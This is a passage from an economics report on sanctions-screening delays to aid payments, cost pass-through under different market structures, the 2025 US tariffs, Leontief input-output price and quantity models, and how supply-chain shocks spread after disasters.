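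Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of caution from that of legal prohibitions by looking at what happens after a government explicitly permits a type of business. In December 2021, OFAC issued general licences to help aid reach Afghanistan. These licences allow anyone to carry out certain transactions without applying first. Gordon cites reports that banks and other companies remained reluctant afterwards. Once a licence covers a transaction, the law no longer explains why a company refuses it, although doubt about the licence's exact terms might.

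None of these studies isolates the effect of the software. The Rusal price changes combine the effect of the listing with traders' fear of a shortage. Borchert and colleagues measured what happened when correspondent banks withdrew, but the banks withdrew because of money-laundering rules as well as sanctions. Allen and Hatfield measured how accurately software matches names but did not follow any payments or shipments.

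Banks' records would allow a much better test. A payment that scores 79 is probably very similar to one that scores 80, but software with a threshold of 80 holds only the second. A researcher could compare how long payments just above and just below the threshold took to arrive, and how many never did. The difference would be an estimate of the harm caused by an alert. It would provide little evidence about payments far from the threshold, or about how well a clerk would have screened the same payments.

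The software might even do less harm than checking by hand. Checking the invented bank's 1,000,000 payments by hand, at one minute each, would take almost 16,700 hours, ten times as long as reviewing the software's alerts. A bank without the software might give up its riskier markets. But reviewing false alerts is part of the cost of checking customers, which many local banks blamed for the loss of their correspondent banks. Software that produced fewer false alerts might have preserved some of those links.

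### Aid supplies and consumer prices

Aid organisations provide some of the clearest examples of lawful goods that arrive late, for several reasons. *Safeguarding humanitarian action beyond financial sanctions* (Gillard and Alderson, 2025), a report for the think tank ODI Global, describes the response to the 2023 earthquake in Syria and Türkiye. Equipment for assessing damage and repairing infrastructure was on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses, so suppliers needed export licences to send it, which slowed the response. Because the law required these licences, even perfect screening software would not have shortened the delay.

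Payments and goods can also fall under different rules. American financial sanctions on Syria contained broad exemptions for aid, but until August 2025 aid organisations needed a licence to export anything there other than food or medicine if more than 10% of its content was American. A bank could therefore approve the payment for a generator while the aid organisation was still waiting for a licence to export it.

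In other cases, banks held back payments out of caution. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted aid from its financial sanctions, but Gillard and Alderson report that banks still avoid payments for non-profit organisations working in high-risk places. Gordon cites a 2021 report on aid to Venezuela by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. All nine organisations the auditors interviewed had seen banks close their accounts, or delay or reject their payments, over concerns about American sanctions. Officials told the auditors that similar delays happen in all conflict zones and high-risk countries, even those without American sanctions, because banks also check for money laundering and terrorist financing.

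Gillard and Alderson based their findings on documents and on interviews with aid organisations and governments between April and October 2025. These sources show how delays arise, but not how many shipments were late or how much the delays harmed the people waiting for them.

There is even less evidence on consumer prices. None of the research described here measures how refused payments affect what households in the affected countries pay in shops. Borchert and colleagues come closest with their estimate for imports, but a fall in the value of imports doesn't show how much prices rose.

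How much the price rises depends on how easily people can do without the good and whether anyone else can supply it. Suppose shipments of an imported medicine fall by 10%, and each 1% rise in its price reduces purchases by 0.5%. The price would have to rise by roughly 20% to bring purchases down to the smaller supply. If another supplier replaced half the missing shipments, the rise would be about 10%.

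An analyst would therefore need to know how much of the medicine failed to arrive and how much came from elsewhere. The country's inflation rate is a poor substitute because sanctions can weaken a country's currency, which makes all its imports more expensive, and many sanctioned countries are also at war. Sanctions on a large exporter can also raise prices in countries that take no part in them. Gordon quotes the historian Nicholas Mulder, who wrote after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that removing Russian commodities from world markets raises import bills in poorer countries that depend on them.

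## Pass-through: how much of a cost rise reaches the next buyer

When diesel, wheat or aluminium becomes more expensive, each firm that buys it decides how much of the increase to add to its own price. Analysts measure this pass-through in money or in percent, and the two measures can give very different figures for the same price rise.

### Money and percent

Suppose a truck stop buys diesel at $4.00 a gallon and sells it at $5.00. The wholesale price rises by 40 cents, and the truck stop raises its own price by 40 cents. In money, pass-through is 100%. In percent, the cost has risen by 10% and the price by 8%, so pass-through is 80%. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition regulator at the time, gives the link between the two measures:

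pass-through in money = pass-through in percent × (price ÷ unit cost)

A firm that passes on every cent of a cost rise can seem to be absorbing part of it when pass-through is measured in percentages. Gautier, Marx and Vertier (2022), in *How do Gasoline Prices Respond to a Cost Shock?*, found that a 1% rise in the wholesale price of petrol raised French pump prices by 0.8%. Wholesale petrol makes up about 80% of the cost of a litre, so a litre costs about 1.25 times as much as the wholesale petrol in it, and pass-through in money is complete (80% × 1.25 = 100%).

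Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, found that when the commodity cost of petrol or food products rises by a dollar per unit, the retail price tends to rise by a dollar too. The same rise is a larger percentage of the price of a cheaper product. According to NBER's summary of this research, *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation*, each 1% rise in the price of coffee beans raises the price of the cheapest fifth of coffees by 0.57% and that of the most expensive fifth by 0.18%, although every packet goes up by the same number of cents.

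### Competitive markets

When many small sellers all face the same cost rise, the share they pass on is

pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when they keep 1% less per unit. Whichever side has the lower elasticity bears more of the cost.

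Suppose haulage costs $100 a load, a rise in diesel prices adds $1 to that cost, the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 2. The formula gives a pass-through of 80%. If the price rises by 80 cents, or 0.8%, customers book 0.4% fewer loads. Hauliers keep 20 cents less per load, or 0.2%, so they also offer 0.4% fewer loads, and supply still matches demand. If hauliers had no other use for their trucks and their supply elasticity were only 0.5, they would bear half the added cost. Over several years they can sell trucks and leave the trade, which makes supply more elastic and moves pass-through towards 100%. This may be why trucking rates include the full cost of state diesel taxes, which last for years.

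The formula applies only if the cost rise reaches every seller. A single haulier whose costs rise in a perfectly competitive market can't raise its price, because its customers would switch to another. If only a few truck stops use pricing software, the hauliers who fill up there may have to absorb the extra ten cents a gallon themselves. If most truck stops use it, or the others follow its prices, nearly every haulier pays more and can pass more on. The umbrella effect therefore increases second-order harm by raising costs for more hauliers and letting each of them pass on a larger share.

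### Monopoly and the shape of demand

How much of a cost rise a monopolist passes on depends on how much more or less sensitive to price its customers become as the price rises. Suppose a wholesaler with no competitors buys a crate of vegetables for $12 and sells it for $16, and would lose 4% of its sales if it raised its price by 1%. At least two kinds of demand fit these figures.

With linear demand, each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales, until at $20 nobody buys. The most profitable price is halfway between the wholesaler's cost and $20. If the cost rises to $13, the price rises to $16.50, so the wholesaler passes on half of the rise. With constant elasticity, a 1% price rise always loses the same percentage of sales, in this case 4%. The most profitable price is then the cost multiplied by e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. Here e is 4, so the price is four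 thirds of the cost. A crate that costs $13 sells for $17.33, and the wholesaler passes on 133% of the rise.

If the crates go to a supermarket that also has no competitors, the wholesaler's price rise becomes the supermarket's cost rise, so the two pass-through rates multiply. If shoppers' demand is linear, a $1 rise in the wholesaler's cost raises the shelf price by $0.25. If their demand has a constant elasticity of 4, the shelf price rises by about $1.78, roughly seven times as much.

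An analyst could not tell which of these would happen from today's price, cost and elasticity alone. Estimating the shape of the demand curve requires sales data at prices far from the usual ones, and RBB Economics found little research that had done so. If an analyst picks a curve because it is easy to work with, that choice largely determines the pass-through estimate.

Competition narrows the range. RBB Economics gives a general formula for sellers whose unit cost does not change with output:

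pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + θ(1 + E))

Here θ runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly, and equals 1/n if n identical sellers each decide how much to supply. E measures the curve of demand. It is 0 for linear demand and −(1 + 1/e) for a constant elasticity e. Applying the formula to both the wholesale and the retail stage gives these results:

| Sellers at each stage | Shoppers pay per $1 cost rise, linear demand | Shoppers pay per $1 cost rise, constant elasticity of 4 |
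|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $1.78 |
| 2 | $0.44 | $1.31 |
| 10 | $0.83 | $1.05 |

More competition raises pass-through in one column and lowers it in the other. The formula assumes constant unit costs, but Ritz (2023) shows that if unit costs rise even modestly with output, more competition can lower pass-through in markets where sellers pass on less than the full cost increase.

The empirical evidence is also inconclusive. Kim and Navarrete (2026) studied the cost increase caused by the American bird flu outbreak of 2014–2015 and found that retailers passed on more of it in places with fewer, larger retailers. That fits the right-hand column of the table. Sangani's dollar-for-dollar results for petrol and food are close to what strong competition would produce. For a chain from diesel to groceries, it is reasonable to start by assuming that firms pass on cost increases dollar for dollar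 in the long run, but pass-through could be very different in a market with one or two dominant firms.

### Delays and contracts

Even complete pass-through takes time. In France, the full change in wholesale petrol prices took about three weeks to reach the pump. Contracts can extend the delay to a year or more.

Suppose a haulier's contracts last a year and come up for renewal evenly through the year. Diesel becomes more expensive for six months, then returns to its old price. The haulier adds the full extra cost to each contract it renews in that time. Half its customers therefore pay a higher rate for twelve months, which adds up to the same amount as every customer paying it for six. An analyst who stopped looking when the diesel price fell would find only a quarter of that total, because the renewed contracts would still be running. The haulier might add less to its renewals if it expected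 the rise to be brief.

Shops that favour prices such as $1.99 can't add a fraction of a cent to the price of a loaf of bread. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) gives two reasons why firms limit themselves to certain prices: shoppers may treat any price from $100 to $109.99 as $100, and round prices spare cash buyers from hunting for exact change. Suppose shops change prices only in steps of ten cents and the cost rises by one cent. Most shops leave the price alone, but about one in ten was already close to raising it and now does so by ten cents, so the average price still rises by about a cent.

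Prices may also rise faster than they fall. Suppose wholesale diesel costs ten cents more per gallon for four weeks. A truck stop raises its price by ten cents at once, but when the wholesale cost falls, it lowers its price by only a cent a week. A haulier who buys a gallon a week pays 40 cents extra while the cost is high and another 45 cents after it has fallen.

Economists disagree about how common it is for sellers to pass on cost rises faster than cost falls, and the pattern may come and go. In *Do Retailers Price Gouge During Supply Shocks?*, Brinkmann and Datta (2026) followed daily prices at about 8,000 British fuel stations around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Before the invasion, stations passed on wholesale rises and falls about equally, and almost in full. Afterwards they passed on much less, and for a time passed on rises faster than falls.

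Brinkmann and Datta attribute the change to more drivers comparing prices. Searches on a price-comparison site rose from about 31,000 a day to more than 750,000. Stations cut their margins more in areas where more people had used the site before the invasion, which suggests that the searches caused the cuts. Once drivers lost interest, stations could rebuild their margins by lowering prices slowly. An estimate of pass-through from a quiet year may therefore be wrong for a year like 2026, when diesel prices made the news.

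### When sellers charge different prices

The formulas so far assume one price for everyone, but nearby fuel stations often charge different prices because some drivers compare prices and others don't. In *Pass-Through with Price Dispersion*, Albrecht and Whitmeyer (2026) model how a cost rise affects such a market when each buyer sees only some sellers' prices and buys from the cheapest of those sellers.

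Suppose wholesale diesel costs $4.00, every driver needs a fixed amount and nobody will pay more than $6.00. One station charges $4.40, taking 20% of the largest possible margin, and another charges $5.60, taking 80%. In the model, a cost rise does not change these shares, because they depend only on which stations drivers compare. When the cost rises by ten cents, the cheap station's price rises by eight cents and the expensive station's by two. The expensive station has less room to raise its price because it already charges close to the most drivers will pay.

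The two rises average five cents, but the average buyer pays about 6.8 cents more because the cheap station sells four times as much fuel in the model. A researcher who averages posted prices without knowing sales would understate what buyers lose. Drivers who shop around still pay less than the others, but they bear more of the cost rise.

Albrecht and Whitmeyer also calculated how much the shape of demand could change these results. If drivers' purchases may fall in a straight line as the price rises, the cheap station passes on between 80% and about 95% of a cost rise, and the expensive one between 20% and about 72%. Not knowing the shape of demand therefore matters much less at the cheap end of the market. With demand of other shapes, pass-through can exceed 100%.

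These results are theoretical, and the main ones assume that a cost rise does not change which sellers people compare. The jump in British drivers' searches is a clear case where it did.

### The tariffs of 2025

Tariffs are the best available test of pass-through because governments publish the date and the rate, whereas an analyst studying pricing software first has to estimate how much it raised the price. Tariffs also raise costs much more for some goods than for others, so analysts can compare how the prices of those goods change.

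The United States raised its average tariff rate from about 3% in January 2025 to about 16% in September. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traces the effect through to American consumer prices. It uses monthly data up to February 2026 on imports in more than 16,000 product categories, factory prices in 293 industries and consumer prices for 67 groups of goods. Those groups cover three quarters of spending on consumer goods other than oil products.

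The researchers first measured pass-through at the border. Importers often pay less than the official tariff rate, because of exemptions or because they switch to suppliers in countries with lower tariffs. Those choices depend partly on prices, so the researchers used the official rate as an instrument for the rate importers actually paid. About 90% of the tariff was passed on to American importers, so foreign exporters absorbed little of it.

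In the same study, a 10% duty on imported materials raised the factory prices of American-made consumer goods by about 2.6%. A 10% duty on competing foreign products raised them by about another 0.7%, because American producers could charge more when their rivals became more expensive. This second increase is an umbrella effect, caused by a tariff instead of software.

When tariffs raised import and factory prices by 10%, shop prices rose by an estimated 5.6%. This is consistent with shops passing on the increase cent for cent. Transport, wholesalers and retailers account for about 53% of what shoppers pay for these goods, so doing so would have raised shop prices by about 4.7%, and the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from that.

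Amiti and colleagues estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports would raise the prices of consumer goods by about 2.6% within a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45% to 4.38%. They report this as pass-through of 26%, which is the percentage rise in prices divided by the tariff rate, so it can be well below 100% even if shoppers pay the whole tariff. Suppose a toy costs the importer $8 at the border and sells for $20. A 10% tariff adds 80 cents, and if the shopper pays all of it, the price rises by only 4%. Including American-made goods in the average lowers the percentage further. In a separate study of retail prices, which Amiti and colleagues cite, Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez found a similar short-run figure of 24%.

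About 1.7 points of the 2.6% come from the higher prices of imported goods. The other 0.9 points, or 36% of the total, come from goods made in the United States. Standard estimates largely miss this second part because shop-price studies that follow imported goods leave it out, and studies that calculate producers' extra costs usually ignore the weaker competition. Import prices rose almost at once, but the contribution of American-made goods roughly doubled between the sixth and the twelfth month. An analyst who measured the harm from pricing software after six months could similarly miss much of it.

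The figure for American-made goods is the least certain part of the study. The estimated response to competing imports is clear only among industries that make consumer goods, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero across all 293 industries. The estimate for imported materials also has a wide margin of error.

The 26% is also measured against goods with less exposure to tariffs. If the tariffs raised every price, for instance by weakening the dollar, the comparison would miss that increase, just as a comparison between petrol stations misses the increase that neighbouring stations make when they follow the software's users. If the tariffs lowered every price by slowing the economy, the true effect would be smaller than 26%.

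Tariffs are also an imperfect guide to cost rises caused by software. The tariffs were large, public and charged to nearly every importer, so a shop could raise its prices knowing that its rivals faced similar costs. A haulier who pays ten cents more at certain truck stops may not know that software caused the increase, or whether competitors pay it too. The tariff results are therefore a better guide to software that nearly every seller uses than to software that few sellers use.

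### How software can change pass-through

Software can also change how much of a cost rise its users pass on, and the shape of demand again determines whether that share goes up or down. If software leads two competing sellers to price as a single owner would, then by RBB Economics' formula they would pass on 50% of a cost rise instead of 67% with linear demand, and 133% instead of 114% with a constant demand elasticity of 4.

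Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, simulated two sellers whose programs learned to set prices by trial and error. After training, the sellers' unit cost fell from 1.00 to 0.70. In the version where both programs could change their prices at every step and saw each other's latest price, one seller passed on an average of 55.6% of the saving and the other 44.0%, over 60 simulated markets.

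The model's demand and costs imply that two sellers competing for immediate profit would have passed on about 94% of the saving, while a single owner of both would have passed on about 25%. The learning programs passed on shares between these two, which is consistent with partial coordination but does not prove it. Tadigotla does not claim that the programs colluded.

The simulation also let prices move only in steps of 0.15, so the whole cost fall equalled two steps. In 882 of the 960 simulated runs across all versions, prices were still changing late in the test, so the programs may not have finished learning. Tadigotla tested one size of cost fall and no cost rise, and used no data from real markets. The result is a reason to look for the same effect in real prices.

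The field evidence is mostly about how quickly prices respond. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay found that large online retailers with faster pricing technology responded quickly when slower rivals changed their prices. *The Speed of Gasoline Price Response in Markets With and Without Edgeworth Cycles* found that cost changes reached drivers two to three times faster in markets where petrol stations constantly undercut one another and then raise prices sharply than in markets where prices move less often. Software that reprices all day might have a similar effect, but the study compared types of market, not stations with and without software.

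None of these field studies measures whether sellers that use pricing software pass on a different share of a cost rise than other sellers do. Using the German petrol data to test this would be circular, because Assad and colleagues inferred adoption partly from changes in how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil. With records of when each station adopted the software, like those Friberg had for Sweden, a researcher could compare how users and non-users responded to the same rise in wholesale prices, provided that enough stations used the software and the others did not just follow their prices.

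## Input-output models: following a price rise across industries

A pass-through rate measures how much of a cost increase one firm passes on to its customer. But a rise in the price of diesel reaches a supermarket through the haulier, the farmer and the packaging maker at once, and those firms also buy from one another. Economists add up the effects through all these routes using an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry.

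### Reading the table

The table below describes an invented economy with three industries, in billions of dollars a year. Each row gives an industry's sales to each buyer, and each column gives an industry's costs.

| | Fuel buys | Transport buys | Food buys | Households buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Transport | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
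| Wages, profits and taxes | 40 | 35 | 75 | | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 100 | 150 | |

An industry's total costs (its column total) equal its total sales (its row total) because profit counts as a cost. Dividing each column by its total gives the cost shares. Transport spends 15 of its 50 billion on fuel, or 30%. Food spends 5% of its costs on fuel and 20% on transport. Real tables have many more industries, along with imports, investment and government spending.

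### The Leontief price model

The Leontief price model, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, turns these shares into prices. Its rule, as Open Risk Manual's *Leontief Price Model* puts it, is that the price an industry receives per unit must equal its total outlays per unit. For an industry j in an economy of n industries, that means

p_j = a_1j p_1 + a_2j p_2 + … + a_nj p_n + v_j

Here p_j is the price of industry j's product, set to 1 in the base year. The coefficient a_1j is the amount of industry 1's product that goes into one unit of industry j's product, where a unit is a dollar's worth at base-year prices. The last term, v_j, is the wages, profits and taxes in each unit. Written for all industries together, the equations become

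p = A′p + v

where p is the list of prices, v is the list of wages, profits and taxes per unit, and A is the grid of coefficients. The mark on A′ means that its rows and columns have changed places, so that each industry's costs run along a row. Moving A′p to the left gives (I − A′)p = v, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The solution is

p = (I − A′)⁻¹v

The exponent −1 denotes the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing. The inverse equals the sum I + A′ + A′² + A′³ + …, where A′ covers an industry's direct purchases, A′² covers its suppliers' purchases, and each further term goes one step back along the supply chain.

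In this form the model calculates every price from v. To study a price rise that begins in one industry, the analyst removes that industry's equation, sets its price to a chosen value and solves the remaining equations. If the price of fuel rises by 10% and fuel makes up 30% of transport's costs, the price of transport rises by 3%. If fuel makes up 5% of food's costs and transport 20%, fuel adds 0.5% to the price of food and transport adds 0.6%. The price of food therefore rises by 1.1%, and more than half of the rise comes through transport.

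If hauliers also spent 10% of their costs on other hauliers, the first 3% rise would add another 0.3% to their costs, then 0.03%, and so on. Transport prices would end up 3.33% higher and food prices 1.17% higher. The inverse adds up such loops in one step, however many industries they pass through.

Setting the fuel price from outside the model matters when the fuel industry buys from its own customers. Suppose fuel sellers spent 10% of their costs on transport. If an analyst modeled a 10% price rise by adding 10% of the old price to fuel sellers' profits, the model would raise transport prices, which would raise fuel costs again, and fuel would end up 10.3% more expensive. An overcharge measured at the pump already includes any feedback of this kind, so the model should hold fuel at the measured price. A new tax belongs in v instead, because the analyst knows the tax but not the final price.

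A 10% rise is much larger than the effects researchers have measured for pricing software. In German markets where two rival stations had both adopted it, pump prices rose by about 3%. If every fuel seller in the invented economy charged 3% more, food would cost 0.33% more. The average German adopter raised prices by less than 0.5%. A rise of that size across the invented economy would raise food prices by less than 0.06%, too little to distinguish from their ordinary movements. The model is the only practical way to estimate the later effects of such a small rise, and its estimates are calculated rather than observed.

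Weber, Lara Jauregui and colleagues (2024), in *Inflation in times of overlapping emergencies*, used the same method to compare American industries, raising the price of one at a time and calculating the effect on overall inflation. They based the size of each rise partly on how much the industry's price usually varies, and partly on how much it moved after the pandemic shutdowns and after Russia's attack on Ukraine. According to lecture slides published by Perspectives Journal (2024), the main result is that some prices matter much more for inflation than others. An overcharge in an industry that supplies most of the others therefore needs closer study than an equally large overcharge on cinema tickets.

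### What the model assumes

In its version of the model, Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research (NIER, 2019) assumes that firms cannot swap one input for another, that production volumes stay constant, and that costs alone determine prices. Using whole industries also means assuming that every firm in an industry buys the same mix of inputs.

Input-output models assume fixed recipes, meaning that firms can't swap one input for another. This makes the estimated price rise too large, because real firms use less of whatever has become expensive. The size of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in the price of fuel relative to other inputs leads a haulier to use about 0.5% less fuel relative to those inputs. The table shows the rise in the price of transport when fuel makes up 30% of a haulier's costs.

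| How easily hauliers can replace fuel | Fuel rises by 10% | Fuel doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed recipes) | 3.00% | 30% |
| A little (elasticity of 0.5) | 2.95% | 26% |
| Enough to keep fuel's share of spending constant (elasticity of 1) | 2.90% | 23% |

Assuming fixed recipes causes almost no error for price changes as small as those from pricing software, but it causes more for a shock like the 2018 jump in aluminium prices. Industries differ in how easily they can substitute one input for another. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) compares a model that uses an elasticity of 0.29 for every industry with one that estimates a separate elasticity for each. With separate elasticities, more expensive imported semiconductors raised car prices by 30.2% less than in the uniform model, while more expensive imported crude oil raised the prices of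 mining support services by 27.4% more. The estimated elasticity is zero in some industries, and fixed recipes are accurate there.

Over a longer period, firms also change suppliers. Vu, Carrella and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Production Networks*, criticise models that hold the network of suppliers fixed. In their simulation, firms learn by trial and error what to charge and which inputs to buy, and the network changes after a shock. The simulated economies are hypothetical, so they illustrate the process but don't estimate how much changing suppliers would reduce a real price rise.

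The model also assumes that each firm passes on its extra costs dollar for dollar. The estimate is too high if firms absorb part of the cost, and too low if they add a percentage margin. NIER's model lets users choose among three rules for profits, one of which keeps profit at a fixed share of revenue. If transport and food firms in the example each kept profit at 10% of their price, transport would rise by 3.3% instead of 3%, and food by 1.3% instead of 1.1%. The model leaves out the umbrella effect because it raises a firm's price only when that firm's costs rise. Cost-based estimates of the 2025 tariffs also left it out.

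The model assumes that volumes stay constant, so it can't represent shortages. When a good is scarce, buyers may bid its price far above its cost, and the model will leave out the extra rise and the output lost by firms that can't get the good. The model can also overestimate price rises. If shoppers buy less food because it costs more, for example, hauliers with idle trucks may cut their rates.

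Finally, an industry average may not fit the particular firms involved. If food travels in refrigerated trucks, and fuel makes up 45% of their costs, the 10% rise in fuel prices raises food prices by 1.4%. If food travels by rail, and fuel makes up 10% of railways' costs, food prices rise by 0.7%. The model also gives only the rise after every firm has adjusted, not how long that takes.

### When goods go missing

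An overcharge leaves goods available at a higher price, but a refused shipment removes them. For missing goods and lost orders, analysts turn to the quantity version of Leontief's model, which holds prices fixed and calculates how much each industry must produce:

x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here x is the list of industries' outputs and f is what households and other final buyers purchase. Lost orders pass from buyers up the chain to suppliers, the opposite direction from cost increases in the price model. If households in the invented economy bought $10 billion less food, hauliers would lose $2 billion of sales. Fuel sellers would lose $1.1 billion, $0.5 billion of it from food firms and $0.6 billion from hauliers. The proportions match those of the price example because both calculations use the same coefficients.

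The engineer Yacov Haimes and colleagues developed the input-output inoperability model, which expresses each industry's loss as a share of its normal output. An inoperability of 0.2 means that an industry produces 20% less than usual. The model then calculates how much inoperability spreads to linked industries. A version that runs over time gives each industry a resilience coefficient, which sets how quickly it recovers. With a coefficient of 0.5, an industry closes half of its remaining gap in each period, so once the cause has gone, a 20% loss shrinks to 10% and then 5%, provided that losses in other industries don't slow its recovery. This version suits a disruption that ends, such as a bank's delay in releasing payments. But the resilience coefficient is hard to know before a disruption, and the method still leaves out prices.

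Price and quantity usually change together. In *An Agent-Based Extension to Sector-Wise Input-Output Recovery Models*, Hurt, Thurner and Klimek (2025) let each industry respond to a change in demand by adjusting its output, its price or both. Their agent-based model is a simulation in which each participant, here a whole industry, follows its own rules. When demand rises, producing more increases what an industry needs from its suppliers, so the effect travels up the supply chain, while charging more raises its customers' costs, so the effect travels down.

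Hurt and colleagues estimated each industry's preference for changing prices or output, using input-output tables for 43 countries and 56 industries between 2000 and 2014. They started the model from one year's table, applied the change in demand that followed, and looked for the mix of price and output changes that best reproduced the next year's table. Most industries mainly adjusted output, but makers of electrical equipment and machinery tended to favour price changes.

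These preferences don't apply directly to the fuel example, because Hurt and colleagues attribute most of each year's changes to demand, whereas pricing software raises costs for the next buyer. An industry that meets extra orders by producing more may still pass on all of a rise in fuel costs. The estimates also mix the two kinds of change in years that had both a cost shock and a demand shock.

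### Why some suppliers matter more than their size

Food firms in the example spend 5% of their costs on fuel, but fuel affects the price of food as if it made up 11%, because the transport they buy also uses fuel. A supplier's importance therefore depends on who buys from its customers as well as on its direct sales.

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows that trouble in a single industry can affect a whole economy when many other industries depend on it. The older view was that such trouble averages out. If 100 equal industries each have independent ups and downs of about 10%, total output varies by only about 1%, because the typical variation shrinks with the square root of the number of industries. This averaging fails in a star-shaped network, where one industry supplies all the others, because a bad year for the supplier hurts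 every customer, and adding more customers does not dilute the effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues then examined the links between 474 American industries in 1997. The network was closer to the star than to a network of equals, since a few industries supplied a very large share of the inputs used by others. Indirect links strengthened the pattern, because some industries supply firms that are important suppliers. Under the older view, dividing an economy into four times as many industries halves the variation in total output. Acemoglu and colleagues' result implies that the variation falls by less than a fifth with the American pattern of indirect links.

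Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, suggest that such calculations overstate the effect on the whole economy. New shocks arrive before firms have finished adjusting to old ones, so a good shock can cancel part of a bad one. In their simulation of a reconstructed American network, growth in total output varied about ten times less than in the usual calculation, which assumes that the economy adjusts fully to each shock. This finding concerns many random shocks that partly cancel out, whereas an overcharge that raises fuel prices for years has time to spread through the network.

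Size also fails as a guide when buyers cannot do without a product. Under a theorem published by Charles Hulten in 1978, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output by

% change in output = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in productivity

The theorem applies to efficient economies. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with the electricity industry, each with sales of about 4% of American GDP. Under the formula, a 10% fall in productivity at either would reduce output by 0.4%. Yet a large cut in electricity would do far more damage than a proportional cut at Walmart, because shoppers can go to other stores but factories can't run without power.

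The formula is exact for very small changes and becomes less accurate as they grow. When buyers can't easily replace a scarce input, they spend a larger share of their money on it, and each further loss of supply reduces output by more than the last. Baqaee and Farhi accounted for the rise in crude oil's share of world spending during the 1970s, which raised their estimate of the damage from that decade's oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. When good substitutes exist, buyers move away from the scarce product, its share of spending shrinks, and the same adjustment lowers the estimate.

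Firms within an industry can usually replace each other, but the products of different industries tend to be hard to substitute for one another. Suppose screening software blocks payments to one of ten similar steel firms. The other nine can supply most of its customers, so the loss stays small. If the software blocks payments to the whole industry, every factory that uses steel has to cut back.

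So far, researchers have used simulations to study how far a rise in mark-ups spreads. *Inflation as an emergent phenomenon* (Biondo and Gallegati, 2026) models firms that add a mark-up to their costs and buy from one another. In the model, pressure on mark-ups caused more inflation than higher borrowing costs did, and a sharp fall in output. Cost increases at the start of the supply chain reached consumers only when makers of consumer goods relied heavily enough on the affected inputs. The software in this report's pricing cases also affects prices through mark-ups, but the simulated firms do not represent any real industry.

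### Tests against natural disasters

To test whether shocks spread along supply chains, researchers have studied disasters, which strike some firms for reasons unrelated to their customers' business. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examines 41 major disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, each of which lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. The researchers worked out who supplied whom from company reports, because listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales.

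They used a difference-in-differences design to compare sales growth among 2,051 customer firms, some of whose suppliers were in counties hit by a disaster. They left out suppliers and customers headquartered within 300 miles of each other, since the same storm might hit both. After a disaster hit a supplier's home county, the customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 10%. Sales did not catch up later, and the customer's shares lost about 1% of their value. There was no such effect when the two firms were not doing business at the time, which makes it unlikely that the disaster simply reduced demand for the customer's products.

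The suppliers in the study accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, and the suppliers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. If only cost shares mattered, customers would have lost about 0.1 points of growth. If every supplier's part had been indispensable and no customer had held any in stock, customers would have lost as much as the suppliers did. The customers' actual loss was between these two amounts, and much closer to the suppliers' loss. A small supplier can therefore cause a large loss when its goods stop arriving, which neither the price model nor Hulten's formula would predict.

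Customers' losses depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat classed a supplier as specific if it made specialised goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents, and customers' sales fell significantly only when a disaster hit a supplier of this type. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, although the disaster had not hit them. Overall, each dollar of sales a supplier lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among its customers. That figure does not measure harm, because sales at successive stages count the same materials more than once. On the economics site VoxEU, the researchers suggest that the results could extend to other problems at single firms, such as strikes. A supplier that cannot receive payments because of a screening error is in a similar position, though nobody has tested that case.

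Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) followed a single, much larger disaster further along the chain. In March 2011, an earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident struck part of north-eastern Japan. The researchers used a credit-rating company's records of the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 Japanese firms, some 21,000 of them in the disaster area. For every other firm, they counted the supply-chain steps to the nearest firm in that area. They then compared sales growth at firms one to four steps away with that at firms five or more steps away in the same industry and prefecture.

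| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

The effect was still 2.1 points among customers four steps away, and 1.0 point among suppliers at the same distance. Carvalho and colleagues left out all firms in the four prefectures around the disaster area to exclude direct damage. Several power stations had shut down, so power cuts could also have caused the losses, but they found the same pattern in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and had no such cuts. When they replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect disappeared. The loss for customers was smaller, at 2.3 points, among firms with a single plant, which could not have had another factory in the disaster area.

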